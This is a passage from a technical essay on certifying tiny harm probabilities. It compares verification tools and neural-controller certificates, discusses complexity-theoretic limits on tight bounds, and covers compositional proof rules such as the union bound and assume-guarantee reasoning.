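Beutner and colleagues compared GuBPI, their interval-based tool, with the 2013 tool by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues on 18 queries. GuBPI's intervals were at most 0.0002 wide on 14 of them. The older tool's narrowest interval was 0.0056 wide, and its upper bound on a probability was above 1 for five queries. GuBPI was slower on most queries, taking up to 124 seconds, while the older tool took at most about 10.

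The two tools gave contradictory bounds on three queries, and simulation supported GuBPI's bounds each time. The largest disagreement was on the program ex-ckd-epi-s, where the older tool returned an interval of 0.5515 to 0.5632 and GuBPI returned 0.0003 to 0.0004.

The smallest clearly positive probability in the comparison lies between 0.0003 and 0.0004. The upper bound is at most about a third above the true value, which is tighter than any of the bounds for the race or the lopsided walk, but it is 400 times too high for a threshold of one in a million. The other small result is GuBPI's interval from 0.0000 to 0.0001 for a query on a program called ex-cart. The older tool's upper bound was 0.1150, so GuBPI's interval is much tighter, but it is still too wide for that threshold. Beutner and colleagues print only four decimal places, which is enough for their main purpose of checking the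 output of statistical software.

For discrete programs with loops, bounds can quickly become loose as dimensions are added, as they did for the random walk that Zaiser and colleagues studied. The tightest bounds come from finite models, where a computer can store one number for each state or compress the model as Dice does. Tightness is mostly a solved problem for models that fit in memory in this form.

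### One in a million for neural controllers

Badings and colleagues have the most relevant results for AI because their policies are neural networks. Each policy must steer a system into a target region without entering an unsafe one, with no time limit. A certified success probability of 0.999999 therefore means that the chance of entering the unsafe region first or never reaching the target is at most one in a million.

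They ran each of the main tests ten times with different random seeds and a 30-minute limit, and counted a test as passed if at least eight runs finished. The method reached 0.999999 on all four tasks with two state variables. Average times were 42 seconds for a simple linear system, 137 seconds each for a pendulum and a collision-avoidance task, and 175 seconds for the linear system with obstacles.

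Results became weaker as the number of variables grew. For systems with three variables, the method certified a probability of 0.999999 for the triple integrator in 454 seconds on average, but only 0.9999 for a planar robot, which allows a hundred times more risk. In experiments that Badings and colleagues describe as preliminary, the method reached 0.9999 for a drone with four variables within 90 minutes, but only for five of the ten seeds.

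Their version of the earlier method, which uses neither the logarithm nor the improved estimates of steepness, reached 0.999 on the simple linear system and 0.8 on the pendulum and on collision avoidance. It failed at every level on the linear system with obstacles. Adding the logarithm alone was enough to reach 0.999999 on three of the four two-variable tasks, but the linear system with obstacles needed both improvements.

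Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.999999 cuts the permitted risk by a factor of 200,000, but it added surprisingly little time. The simple linear system took no longer, and the other three two-variable tasks took between 1.7 and 2 times as long. Adding one state variable was a bigger obstacle than raising the threshold.

The learned certificates were still much steeper than they had to be. In the obstacle task, the distance from the starting region to the nearest obstacle is 0.4, so the logarithmic certificate needs a steepness of at least 35. The network the method found had a steepness between 92 and 421. A certificate closer to the minimum would allow a coarser grid, so better training might extend the method somewhat without any new theory.

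These experiments have limited implications for other AI systems because the learner adjusts the policy as well as the certificate when the verifier finds a violation. Training has therefore made the network that passes easy to verify. The initial training also penalised steep policies. Badings and colleagues then tried starting policies from four standard learning algorithms without that penalty. The method still certified most of them at 0.999999, but no single choice of settings worked for every task.

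The other limitation is that the true risk may be zero. In the simple linear task, the system starts with its first coordinate 0.2 to 0.25 away from zero. The target region extends to 0.2, the unsafe region begins at 1.4, and noise can move that coordinate by at most 0.01 per step. A simple rule that applies a control signal of 0.2 towards the centre is certain to reach the target in one step, though the trained network may behave differently. Certifying this task at a threshold of one in a million therefore doesn't show that the method could certify a system whose true risk is half the threshold.

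### Competition results and larger systems

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a friendly competition among tools that verify or control systems with random behaviour. One new entrant, PRoTECT, searches for polynomial barrier functions. Its users sought the highest confidence they could get on each problem. They got 0.999 for a building's heating system with four variables, in about 2 seconds, and 0.95 for an automated anaesthesia system with three variables. The bounds on harm are therefore 0.001 and 0.05, which are 1,000 and 50,000 times the running threshold.

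Some of the competition's problems are larger than this. The sewage system has 11 continuous variables, and a chain of integrators with linear dynamics has 50. But tools that divide the state space into cells often can't handle the full problems, so the organisers added versions with fewer variables. The autonomous vehicle went from seven variables to three, the patrol robot from four to two, and the building system from seven to one.

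The competition report also estimates a collision risk below one in a million for two self-driving cars that move into the same lane. Each car has five continuous variables. The lowest collision probability was 5.4 × 10⁻⁷, in the setting where one car could detect the other from furthest away. This is an estimate from multilevel splitting, not a certified bound. Plain simulation recorded no collisions in that setting. In a more dangerous setting, where plain simulation did record collisions, the two methods gave 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 7.9 × 10⁻⁵.

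*StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolbox that finds barrier functions for systems with bell-curve noise. It was tested on more than 30 cases, going up to a quadrotor with six variables. On these cases, PRoTECT and an older tool often returned only the trivial bound that the probability of safety is at least 0. The new toolbox sometimes raised that bound from 0 to 1.0, and it ran up to 1,000 times faster than its closest competitor.

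The safety probability of 1.0 must have been rounded, because bell-curve noise has no upper limit and always has some chance of pushing a system out of the bounded region it is meant to stay in. To one decimal place, a 4 percent risk and a one-in-a-billion risk both give a safety probability of 1.0. Most of this research aims to turn a useless bound into a useful one, and for that purpose the difference between 0.999 and 0.999999 hardly matters.

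The quadrotor result also depends on two simplifications, a linear model and a short time horizon. The largest nonlinear system tested, a unicycle, has only four variables. Polynomial barrier functions gave no useful bound for it, but functions that are constant within each cell of a grid did. Every test covered only ten time steps, and the bound from a barrier function, η + βN, grows with the number of steps N. If η is zero and the bound is one in a million after ten steps, it reaches 0.0036 after an hour at ten steps per second.

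Barrier functions of this kind can also give loose bounds. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) notes that the standard version for a limited number of steps "can be overly conservative in some cases". Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, gives the exact probability, but it is generally infeasible for systems with many dimensions.

A bound can also be high because the system's actual risk is high. Mazouz and colleagues illustrate their toolbox with a two-variable linear system that keeps 95 percent of its position at each step and receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first variable has to stay between −1 and 1. Even if the system starts in the middle, its chance of being outside that range after ten steps is about 10⁻⁴, so no sound method could certify a bound of one in a million for it.

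### The results side by side

The next table gives the smallest certified harm probability for some of these systems. "Harm" means anything the specification forbids, including failure to reach the target in the tasks of Badings and colleagues.

| System | Source | State variables | Certified bound on harm | Bound divided by truth | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-variable random walk | Wang and colleagues | 3 | 10⁻³²³⁰ | Unknown | 1.2 s |
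| Lopsided walk, limit of 600 steps | Wang and colleagues | 2 | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 49 | 0.7 s |
| Tortoise and hare, head start of 45 | Wang and colleagues | 2 | 8.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.5 | 0.7 s |
| Random walk on unreliable hardware | Wang and colleagues | 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | Almost exactly 1 | 0.6 s |
| Short program ex-ckd-epi-s | Beutner and colleagues | Not applicable | 0.0004 | At most about 1.3 | 0.9 s |
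| Four control tasks | Badings and colleagues | 2 | 10⁻⁶ | Unknown | 42 to 175 s |
| Triple integrator | Badings and colleagues | 3 | 10⁻⁶ | Unknown | 454 s |
| Planar robot | Badings and colleagues | 3 | 10⁻⁴ | Unknown | 400 s |
| Drone, 5 of 10 seeds | Badings and colleagues | 4 | 10⁻⁴ | Unknown | Up to 90 min |
| Building automation | Abate and colleagues | 4 | 0.001 | Unknown | 2.2 s |
| Automated anaesthesia | Abate and colleagues | 3 | 0.05 | Unknown | 1.9 s |

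The times come from different computers and aren't directly comparable. The bounds below one in a million are all for programs whose steps follow simple arithmetic rules, so an exponential formula fits them well. For the neural controllers, the bound is the threshold that Badings and colleagues chose to test, and the method might have certified lower bounds on the easier tasks.

The ratio of the bound to the true probability is known only for the short program and for systems simple enough to calculate directly, which hardly need a certificate. Nobody has published a matching lower bound for the control tasks. Simulation could provide a rough check, but if the true risk is 10⁻⁹ or zero, millions of runs will show no harm and so give little information about how loose the bound is.

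### What the benchmarks leave out

All the certified control systems in the table have four state variables or fewer, and their equations fit on a few lines. For the 12-variable quadrotor that Dietrich and colleagues tested, the available bound was a statistical one of about 0.014. World models for a power grid or a hospital would have far more variables, probably too many for people to write them all by hand.

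The running times also leave out human work. Before running their optimiser, Wang and colleagues worked out by hand which values each program's variables can take and, where the method required it, proved by hand that the program ends with probability 1. They note that other tools can automate both jobs. Badings and colleagues chose some training settings separately for each task. This manual work is reasonable in a research paper, but it would grow with the size of the system.

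The benchmarks rarely include nondeterminism, meaning choices with no assigned probabilities. Wang and colleagues exclude it. One version of the competition's patrol robot includes a disturbance that can take any value within a range, so a bound for that robot has to hold in the worst case.

Most importantly, the experiments assume the noise is known exactly. Wang and colleagues use fixed probabilities for each random choice, and Mazouz and colleagues use bell curves with known widths. Badings and colleagues use a triangular distribution, which they chose to keep the software simple. Tiny bounds can be very sensitive to these assumptions. If the lopsided walk moves forward with probability 0.73 instead of 0.75, the best exponential bound for 600 steps rises from 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, about 18,000 times higher.

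One new problem in the 2025 competition is based on measurements instead. The task is to design a controller that keeps the water level in a tower within limits while demand varies at random. The demand data come from a Danish waterworks with 3,700 consumers, which recorded consumption every 15 minutes for 88 days, giving about 8,400 measurements. The average daily pattern misses some of the peaks in these data.

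## Is it provably hard to bound small probabilities tightly?

The systems in these benchmarks are small, and better software may extend the methods to larger ones. Complexity theory studies whether there are limits that no software can overcome. It classifies problems by how fast the time to solve them grows with their size. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

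Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying every group. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, so any conclusion that a problem is hard because it is NP-hard depends on assuming P ≠ NP.

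### Satisfiability as a probability

A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables with AND, OR and NOT. The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether at least one assignment of values makes the formula true, and it is NP-hard.

We can turn any formula into a world model. The model tosses a fair coin for each of the n variables, and harm occurs if the formula comes out true. If s assignments satisfy the formula, the harm probability is

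p = s/2ⁿ.

An unsatisfiable formula gives p = 0, and a satisfiable one gives p of at least 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose a verifier always returns an upper bound U within a factor K of p, so that p ≤ U ≤ Kp. Then U is zero for every unsatisfiable formula and positive for every satisfiable one, so the verifier solves SAT. This holds for any finite K, even a trillion.

Computing p exactly means counting the satisfying assignments, which seems to be harder still. Theorists call the class of such counting problems #P ("sharp-P"). In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow cites a theorem by Toda, which implies that a fast method for counting would also solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that extends NP. Yet simulating the model takes only n coin tosses. More generally, Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* states that, under reasonable assumptions, a computer can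 efficiently sample from some distributions whose probabilities it cannot efficiently calculate.

Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that the number of simulation runs needed for a given relative error is finite only if the probability is above zero. Deciding whether any finite number of runs is enough is therefore NP-hard.

This proof depends on telling zero from almost zero, which engineers rarely need to do, but the difficulty extends beyond that distinction. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, studied restricted classes of formulas, including monotone ones, which contain no NOT. Setting every variable to true satisfies a monotone formula, but Roth proved that counting all the satisfying assignments is still intractable. For most of the restricted classes, Roth proved that even approximating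 the count is intractable.

A safety example shows how bad the approximation can be. Suppose harm occurs at a plant only when at least one member of every listed pair of components has failed. A component can belong to many pairs, and each component fails independently with a very small probability q. Nearly all the risk comes from the smallest sets of failures that include a member of every pair. If those sets have k members, the probability of harm p is roughly qᵏ.

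One quick way to get a sound bound is to pick pairs from the list one at a time, never reusing a component, until no more fit. If this gives M pairs, harm requires a failure in each of them, so p is at most (2q)ᴹ. The 2M components in these pairs include at least one from every pair on the list (otherwise another pair would have fit), so k is at most 2M. The bound's exponent is therefore at least about half the true exponent in magnitude. For a true probability of 10⁻²⁰, the bound would be around 10⁻¹⁰ or smaller.

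Reliably getting more than half of the exponent right is NP-hard. Finding k is the minimum vertex cover problem. *OpenAI Math* (Fortnow, 2026), a catalogue of results that OpenAI released in October 2026, lists a proof that approximating k within any fixed factor below two is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient verifier can get even 51 percent right for every such plant.

### Twenty bits

These arguments concern probabilities that may be 2⁻ⁿ or smaller. At a fixed threshold of one in a million, the SAT argument fails. One satisfying assignment of 20 bits has probability 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, just under the threshold. If the formula has more than 20 variables, a single satisfying assignment is even less likely, and the system meets the threshold whether or not that assignment exists. If it has 20 or fewer, a computer can try every assignment almost instantly, since there are at most about a million.

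The next table shows how many bits are needed for a single assignment's probability to fall below each threshold, and how long it would take to try every assignment at a billion per second.

| Threshold | Bits | Assignments | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 1.0 million | 0.001 seconds |
| 10⁻⁹ | 30 | 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 10⁻¹² | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

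The argument requires the threshold to shrink exponentially as the system grows. Dividing a fixed risk budget among decisions shrinks it much more slowly. Splitting a one-in-a-million budget equally among a million decisions lowers the threshold for each from about 2^-20 to about 2^-40, and each further doubling of the number of decisions only halves it.

A model with thousands of random bits is too large for trying every assignment, but sampling still works. What stays hard at a fixed threshold is an exact comparison. Suppose harm occurs if 20 coins all land heads, or if the first lands tails and a formula on n other coins comes out true. Then

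p = 2⁻²⁰ + s/2ⁿ⁺¹,

and deciding whether p is at most 2⁻²⁰ again solves SAT. But this only affects systems that sit almost exactly on the threshold. If the slack is at least two, some tens of millions of runs settle the matter with high confidence.

### Unlikely evidence

Conditioning on an observation can make the problem hard again at any threshold. Suppose a formula has 100 variables, each set by a fair coin flip. An alarm sounds whenever the formula is true, and sounds with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰ when it is false. The problem is to find the probability that the formula is true, given that the alarm sounded.

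If the formula is unsatisfiable, the alarm must be false and the answer is 0. If even one assignment satisfies the formula, that assignment had a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰ times the probability of a false alarm, so the answer is almost exactly 1. A verifier that can tell these two cases apart solves SAT, and doing so with a threshold of one in a million is no easier than with a threshold of one in two.

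*An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) states that approximating a conditional probability "in any sense" is NP-hard in belief networks, even with one piece of evidence. Belief networks are models built from random variables that each depend directly on certain others. According to the textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, the problem is hard when the absolute error must be below 0.5. A weaker requirement is easy to meet, because an answer of one-half is always within 0.5 of the true probability.

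Dagum and Luby's theorem covers networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, like the false alarm above. Models of catastrophes also tend to contain very small probabilities. If the evidence is fairly common, though, there is no difficulty. When one run in a hundred agrees with the evidence, engineers can simulate a hundred times as many runs and discard the runs that don't.

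Posterior probabilities are harder to bound tightly for world models fitted to data, because the data are usually very improbable under the model. Some of these models have simple formulas for the posterior, and others have structure that an algorithm can exploit. But no efficient method can work for all of them unless P = NP, which matters for any guardrail that relies on posterior probabilities.

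### Adversaries and endless runs

Nondeterminism also makes the problem hard, even without rare events. When an adversary sets the n variables instead of coin tosses, the worst-case probability of harm is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it isn't, so checking whether that probability is below one in a million solves SAT. If the adversary can also respond to random events as they happen, the problem is as hard as any solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that contains all of NP and probably much more.

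These results apply to models described compactly, with variables or a program. For a model whose states are listed one by one, linear programming finds the worst-case probability in time polynomial in the length of the list, but 100 yes-or-no variables produce about 10³⁰ states.

An unlimited horizon can also force the harm probability to be either 0 or 1. Suppose a model tosses 100 fresh coins at every step and never stops. If the formula has even one satisfying assignment, the coins will eventually produce it, so the harm probability is 1. Otherwise it is 0. I think this is a concern for guarantees that cover unlimited time more than for long deployments, because over a million steps a single satisfying assignment contributes a risk below 10⁻²⁴.

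For programs with unlimited memory and no time limit, no algorithm can tightly bound the probability of harm in every case. If a final line that causes harm is added to any program, the probability of harm is 1 if the program ever finishes and 0 if it runs forever, and Turing proved that no algorithm can always tell which. A time limit makes the problem decidable, but it remains NP-hard. Even for the restricted programs that Wang and colleagues consider, their algorithm for finding a nearly optimal exponential bound is not guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

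### Certainty instead of confidence

Suppose a model takes 100 random bits as input, with no evidence and no adversary, and a verifier can only run it and observe the result. Three million harmless runs give 95 percent confidence that the probability of harm is below one in a million. To be certain of that bound, the verifier must assume that every untried input is harmful, so it must try 99.9999 percent of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ inputs.

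Knowing something about the shape of the harmful set helps little in bounding its probability. Bárány and Füredi proved this in 1987 for the volume of a convex body, a solid without dents or holes, when an algorithm can only check whether chosen points lie inside it. Elekes had explained slightly earlier why the volume is hard to bound.

Suppose the body lies within a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and all N points that the algorithm tests inside the ball belong to the body. The body may be the whole ball, or just the smallest convex shape that contains the tested points. That shape is covered by N smaller balls, each with the line from the large ball's centre to one of the tested points as its diameter. Each smaller ball has a radius of at most one-half, and so at most 2⁻ᵈ of the large ball's volume. The shape therefore fills at most N/2ᵈ of the large ball.

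In 100 dimensions, after a billion tests, the two possible volumes differ by a factor of more than 10²¹, and a sound upper bound must be at least as large as the larger one. Bárány and Füredi strengthened the result by showing that, for any deterministic algorithm that makes polynomially many queries, there are d-dimensional bodies for which its upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at least (cd/log d)ᵈ, where c is a constant.

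Two years later, Dyer, Frieze and Kannan found a randomised algorithm that, with high probability, estimates the volume within any chosen relative error in polynomial time. Much like multilevel splitting, it starts from a small ball inside the body and builds a series of larger convex shapes, each at most about twice the volume of the one before, ending with the body itself. It uses a random walk to sample points from each shape and counts the fraction that fall in the previous one. Dividing the ball's volume by the product of these fractions gives an estimate of the body's volume. Accepting high confidence instead of certainty therefore reduces the error from exponential to small, at least for convex sets.

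The lower bounds for deterministic algorithms hold only if the verifier treats the model as a black box. A verifier that reads the model's code may do much better, but whether it always can is an open question about randomness. For example, random sampling can estimate in polynomial time how often a circuit of logic gates outputs "harm" on random input bits, within a fixed additive error such as 10⁻⁷. Most theorists believe that randomness adds no real power to polynomial-time computation. If this is true in its standard strong form, which lets an algorithm give any answer in borderline cases, a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can make the same estimate. Adding the error to that estimate would give a certified upper bound, which would be tight enough for a threshold of one in a million whenever the slack is at least two.

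Nobody has such an algorithm, and a polynomial running time could still be far too long in practice. But a proof that the task is hard would be surprising. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow goes through Lautemann's proof that problems with efficient randomised algorithms lie in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This implies that if P = NP, randomness adds no power to polynomial-time algorithms.

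*Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists, among OpenAI's October results, a proof that randomness adds no power to algorithms whose memory grows only logarithmically with input size. This partial answer adds little to what verifiers can certify, because such an algorithm has only polynomially many states, so solving linear equations already gives its exact probabilities.

### Counting with a SAT solver

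Approximate counting looks much easier than exact counting if a SAT solver is available. Stockmeyer showed in 1983 that a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of satisfying assignments if it may consult an NP *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers any SAT question immediately. The usual randomised version works like this:

1. Add a random parity condition to the formula, such as "an odd number of these variables are true". About half of the satisfying assignments survive.
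2. Keep adding conditions. After k of them, about s/2ᵏ assignments survive.
3. Ask the oracle each time whether any are left. The point at which the answer changes from yes to no gives a rough value for s.

To sharpen the estimate, the algorithm applies the same procedure to t copies of the formula joined by AND, each with its own variables. If the original formula has s satisfying assignments, the combined formula has sᵗ. If the estimate of sᵗ is within a factor of 4, its t-th root is within a factor of 4^(1/t) of s.

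The result is a statistical estimate, since unlucky parity conditions can make it wrong. But a related idea, which Sipser published the same year, gives a sound upper bound. The certificate is a list of k hash functions, each giving every assignment a k-bit label. For each harmful assignment, at least one function must give it a label that no other harmful assignment shares. Each function has only 2ᵏ possible labels, so there can be at most k × 2ᵏ harmful assignments. Sipser proved that a suitable list exists whenever there are at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ harmful assignments, and a random list works at least half the time.

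For example, suppose 2⁶⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ assignments of 100 bits are harmful, so p is 9.1 × 10⁻¹³. A list of 61 functions can certify a bound of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is 122 times p, but a bound could be about 1.1 million times p and still meet a threshold of one in a million. To check the list, a solver has to prove that no harmful assignment shares its label with another harmful assignment under every one of the 61 functions. This is a single SAT question containing 62 copies of the harm formula, and it may well be too hard for present solvers. In principle, though, a good SAT solver is enough to certify a fairly tight bound on a tiny probability.

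### Proofs from autumn 2026

Two recent results by AI systems look as if they might change this picture. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Valiant conjectured in 1979.

The theorem concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute it, choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them, and add up the products for all possible choices. If every entry is 0 or 1, the permanent counts the ways of pairing rows with columns using only the 1s. Valiant proved that this is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. Anthropic's proof shows that for an n × n table, any circuit made of additions and multiplications needs at least

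2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

operations for some constant c, which is more than any polynomial. OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. If c were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, the formula would give about 3 million operations for n = 1,000, while the best known method takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

The theorem places no limit on certified bounds. It does not show that counting is hard for an ordinary computer, because programs can do more than add and multiply. They can also inspect individual bits, for example, and Fortnow stresses that nobody knows whether a computer can solve #P problems in polynomial time. The theorem also covers only exact values, and Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda had already found a randomised algorithm that approximates the permanent of any table without negative entries, to within any chosen relative error, in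 polynomial time.

A result from October bears on counting more directly, and it points the other way. The exponential-time hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT, a version of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions on three variables each, takes time 2^(cn) for some positive c. OpenAI refuted it. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm also *counts* satisfying assignments, and apart from a polynomial factor its running time is

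2^(Cn log log n/√(log n))

for some constant C. Arguments that used the hypothesis to show that exact harm probabilities take fully exponential time have therefore lost their basis.

The algorithm has no practical benefit for now. With C = 1 and base-2 logarithms, the exponent for a million variables is 0.97n, compared with n for trying every assignment. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the search method that practical SAT solvers use. Translating a problem into 3-SAT can also add many variables, which is why the algorithm offers no improvement for the travelling salesman problem. Translating a long world model would probably cause the same problem.

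Neither result has changed expert opinion on P versus NP much. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP dropped from 97 to 95 percent after the hypothesis was refuted, then rose to 96 percent after VP ≠ VNP was proved.

### Systems designed to be verifiable

A worst-case theorem rules out an efficient verifier that succeeds on every model, but it doesn't show that any particular system is hard to verify. Someone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the product, even if nobody else can find them. Similarly, engineers who design a system around a safety argument start with the argument, so they don't have to find one for the finished system.

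If harm occurs exactly when at least one of m listed events occurs, adding up the events' probabilities gives a bound on p, the probability of harm, that is at most m times too high. This is because p is at least the probability of the likeliest event. The tank has such a list, made up of 22 short runs of jams. The plant with its pairs of components was difficult because nobody had such a list, and finding the smallest dangerous combinations was NP-hard. A designer can avoid that search by keeping the causes of harm few and explicit, or by building the system from parts that engineers can check separately.

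Experience with SAT supports this reply. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow writes that people used to give up on a problem when it proved NP-complete, but now have reason to try other approaches because modern tools solve or approximate many practical cases well. Fortnow adds that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers that work fine on the problems people care about.

The reply is weaker for learned systems. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can answer general questions about what arbitrary programs compute. Fortnow argues that programmers still understood most well-designed programs, whereas nobody understands how neural networks compute what they do. Nobody designs a trained network around a safety argument, unless the training favours networks that are easy to verify, as it did in the experiments of Badings and colleagues.

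A regulator could require developers to provide a certificate with every system. The regulator would then only need to check certificates, and developers would have to deal with the hardness of verifying arbitrary systems. The regulator would reject some safe systems because they lacked a proof, and developers would have to give up designs that work well but that nobody can analyse.

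## Can a large system be certified part by part?

Engineers who want a system they can verify usually build it from parts and prove a small statement about each one, so that they don't have to check every combination of the parts' states. A thousand components with ten states each have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ joint states, but checking the components one at a time involves only 10,000 states.

The simplest way to combine the statements is the addition rule from the tank proof, also called the union bound. Suppose harm can occur only if at least one of a thousand components fails, and each fails with probability at most 10⁻⁹. The probability of harm is then at most 10⁻⁶, regardless of how the failures depend on one another.

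Each of the 1,000 components must meet a threshold a thousand times stricter than the whole system's, 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁶. This makes a statistical test a thousand times longer, but raises the minimum steepness of a logarithmic certificate by only 50%. Certification also requires proof that harm is impossible while every component works, and that each component's 10⁻⁹ bound holds regardless of what the other 999 do.

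### Redundancy and common causes

The union bound adds the parts' failure probabilities, and a sum is never smaller than its largest term, so it can't certify a reliable system made of unreliable parts. Redundancy can make such a system reliable, because harm then requires several failures at once. Dalrymple and colleagues make this argument with fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If two redundant components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, both fail with probability at most 1/n². For example, two independent safeguards that each fail once in a thousand uses fail together once in a million. Their examples of redundancy are a car that detects objects with lidar, cameras and radar, and a group of AI models that all screen the same inputs for malicious content.

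If two safeguards each have a certified failure probability of at most one in a thousand, the best guaranteed bound on both failing is also one in a thousand without proof that they fail independently. The second safeguard might fail exactly when the first does. The Fréchet bound limits the probability of two events happening together to that of the less likely one. Adding eight more safeguards of the same quality would not improve the bound.

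Even a rare common cause can account for nearly all the risk. Suppose a power cut disables both safeguards with probability 10⁻⁴, and each still fails once in a thousand uses overall. Apart from power cuts, each then fails with probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁴, so both fail with probability

10⁻⁴ + (9 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴.

The risk is about a hundred times what it would be if the safeguards were independent, and the power cut accounts for more than 99 percent of it. Adding a third safeguard on the same power supply would still leave the risk at 10⁻⁴.

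Testing the two safeguards separately would not reveal whether they tend to fail together, because each fails once in a thousand uses in either case. Testing them together would, but it takes 3 million runs without a joint failure, and redundancy was supposed to make that much testing unnecessary. Joint failures are a worry with AI models that screen inputs, because models that learned from similar data may miss the same attacks, and an attacker will look for inputs that get past all of them.

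Within a world model, though, a verifier can prove independence. Let f₁ and f₂ be certificates for the failure of two safeguards, scaled so that each is at least 1 after a failure and its starting value is the bound. The sum f₁ + f₂ is a certificate for "at least one fails", which gives the union bound. Either function alone is a certificate for "both fail", which gives the Fréchet bound. The product f₁ × f₂ is also a certificate for "both fail", with a far smaller starting value, but only if the random draws that affect one safeguard are independent of those that affect the other. Otherwise the average of the product can rise even though neither function rises on average.

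### The assume-guarantee rule

Most components interact, so a statement about one usually depends on how the others behave. In *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2010) gave a rule for combining such statements and automated the checks. They model components as probabilistic automata, which slightly generalise Markov decision processes. Components running side by side take certain labelled actions together, and an *adversary* makes every choice for which the model specifies no probabilities.

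Let M₁ and M₂ be two components, and let A and G be safety properties, meaning that any violation shows up after finitely many actions. (A finite automaton must be able to recognise the violations.) A may refer only to actions of M₁, and G only to actions of M₂ or actions that A refers to. The rule has two premises:

1. Under every adversary, M₁ satisfies A with probability at least a.
2. Under every adversary of M₂ for which A holds with probability at least a, G holds with probability at least g.

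If ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A⟩≥a and ⟨A⟩≥a M₂ ⟨G⟩≥g both hold, then so does ⟨true⟩ M₁‖M₂ ⟨G⟩≥g, which means that M₁ and M₂ running together satisfy G with probability at least g under every adversary.

In the paper's example, M₁ is a controller that shuts down a device when it detects a problem. It should send a warning first, but it skips this step with probability 0.2. M₂ is the device, which always powers down correctly after a warning but fails with probability 0.1 without one. A is "the warning comes before the shutdown" and G is "the device never fails".

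The first premise holds with a = 0.8. For the second, we replace the controller with an adversary that must give the device a warning with probability at least 0.8. The worst adversary withholds the warning with probability 0.2, so the device fails with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The rule therefore gives g = 0.98, which is exactly the true value for the combined system.

Checking the second premise is a case of multi-objective model checking, which determines whether one adversary can meet several conditions at once. Solving a linear program shows whether any adversary satisfies the assumption but breaks the guarantee. If none does, the premise holds. The check takes time polynomial in the size of M₂ combined with the automata for A and G, and this time does not depend on M₁.

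*Compositional probabilistic verification through multi-objective model checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2013), an extended version of the work, computes the whole trade-off between assumption and guarantee. For the device, the trade-off is g = 0.9 + 0.1a, where a is the assumed minimum probability that the controller gives the warning and g is the guaranteed minimum probability that the device does not fail. For the device to fail at most once in a million shutdowns, the controller may skip the warning at most once in 100,000. The two probabilities multiply here because, in the device's model, a shutdown without warning has a 10 percent chance of causing failure whatever the controller did before.

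Longer systems need a chain of such premises. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) illustrates this with a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver, without requiring a model of all three together. The sender's message suffers a collision with probability below 0.1. If that bound holds, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8, and if that second bound holds too, the message arrives with probability at least 0.7.

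Sometimes each component relies on the other. Showing that M₁ behaves well if M₂ does, and that M₂ behaves well if M₁ does, would prove nothing, since both could misbehave. The circular rule of Kwiatkowska and colleagues avoids this problem by starting with a property of M₂ that holds unconditionally. That property is used to prove a property of M₁, which is then used to prove the final property of M₂, so the proof never assumes its own conclusion.

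Another of their rules allows the failure probabilities of components that share no actions to be multiplied, as redundancy arguments require. In their example of n coin flips, using independence raises the lower bound on the chance that at least one coin avoids tails from 1/2 to 1 − 1/2ⁿ. For 20 coins, the upper bound on the chance of all tails therefore falls from 1/2 to about one in a million.

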